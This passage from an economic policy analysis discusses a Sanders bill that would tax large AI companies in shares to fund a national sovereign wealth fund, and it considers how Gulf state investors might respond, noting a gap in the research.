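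A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would make the American public a shareholder in large AI companies by imposing a one-time tax, payable in shares, to start a national sovereign wealth fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the plan includes dividend payments and money for housing and other public needs. If such a fund took 20 per cent of each owner's stake in a lab, a Gulf fund that owned 2 per cent of the lab would be left with 1.6 per cent. The lab could still raise money for new projects on much the same terms if investors believed the government would not repeat the tax.

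### Research on the question

No published study seems to have measured how far Gulf money would offset the effect of a tax on AI profits. Gan models the race without taxes or investors, and Faivre and Cen discuss how companies might avoid AI taxes without estimating how state investors would respond. Older research on sovereign wealth funds compares their investments with those of private buyers but does not examine what the funds do when a tax drives private buyers away.

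The strategic benefit is the hardest number to find. Researchers could estimate it if a Gulf fund bought new shares in a lab at a price that well-informed private investors had refused, but so far Gulf funds have mostly bought shares that many other investors also wanted.
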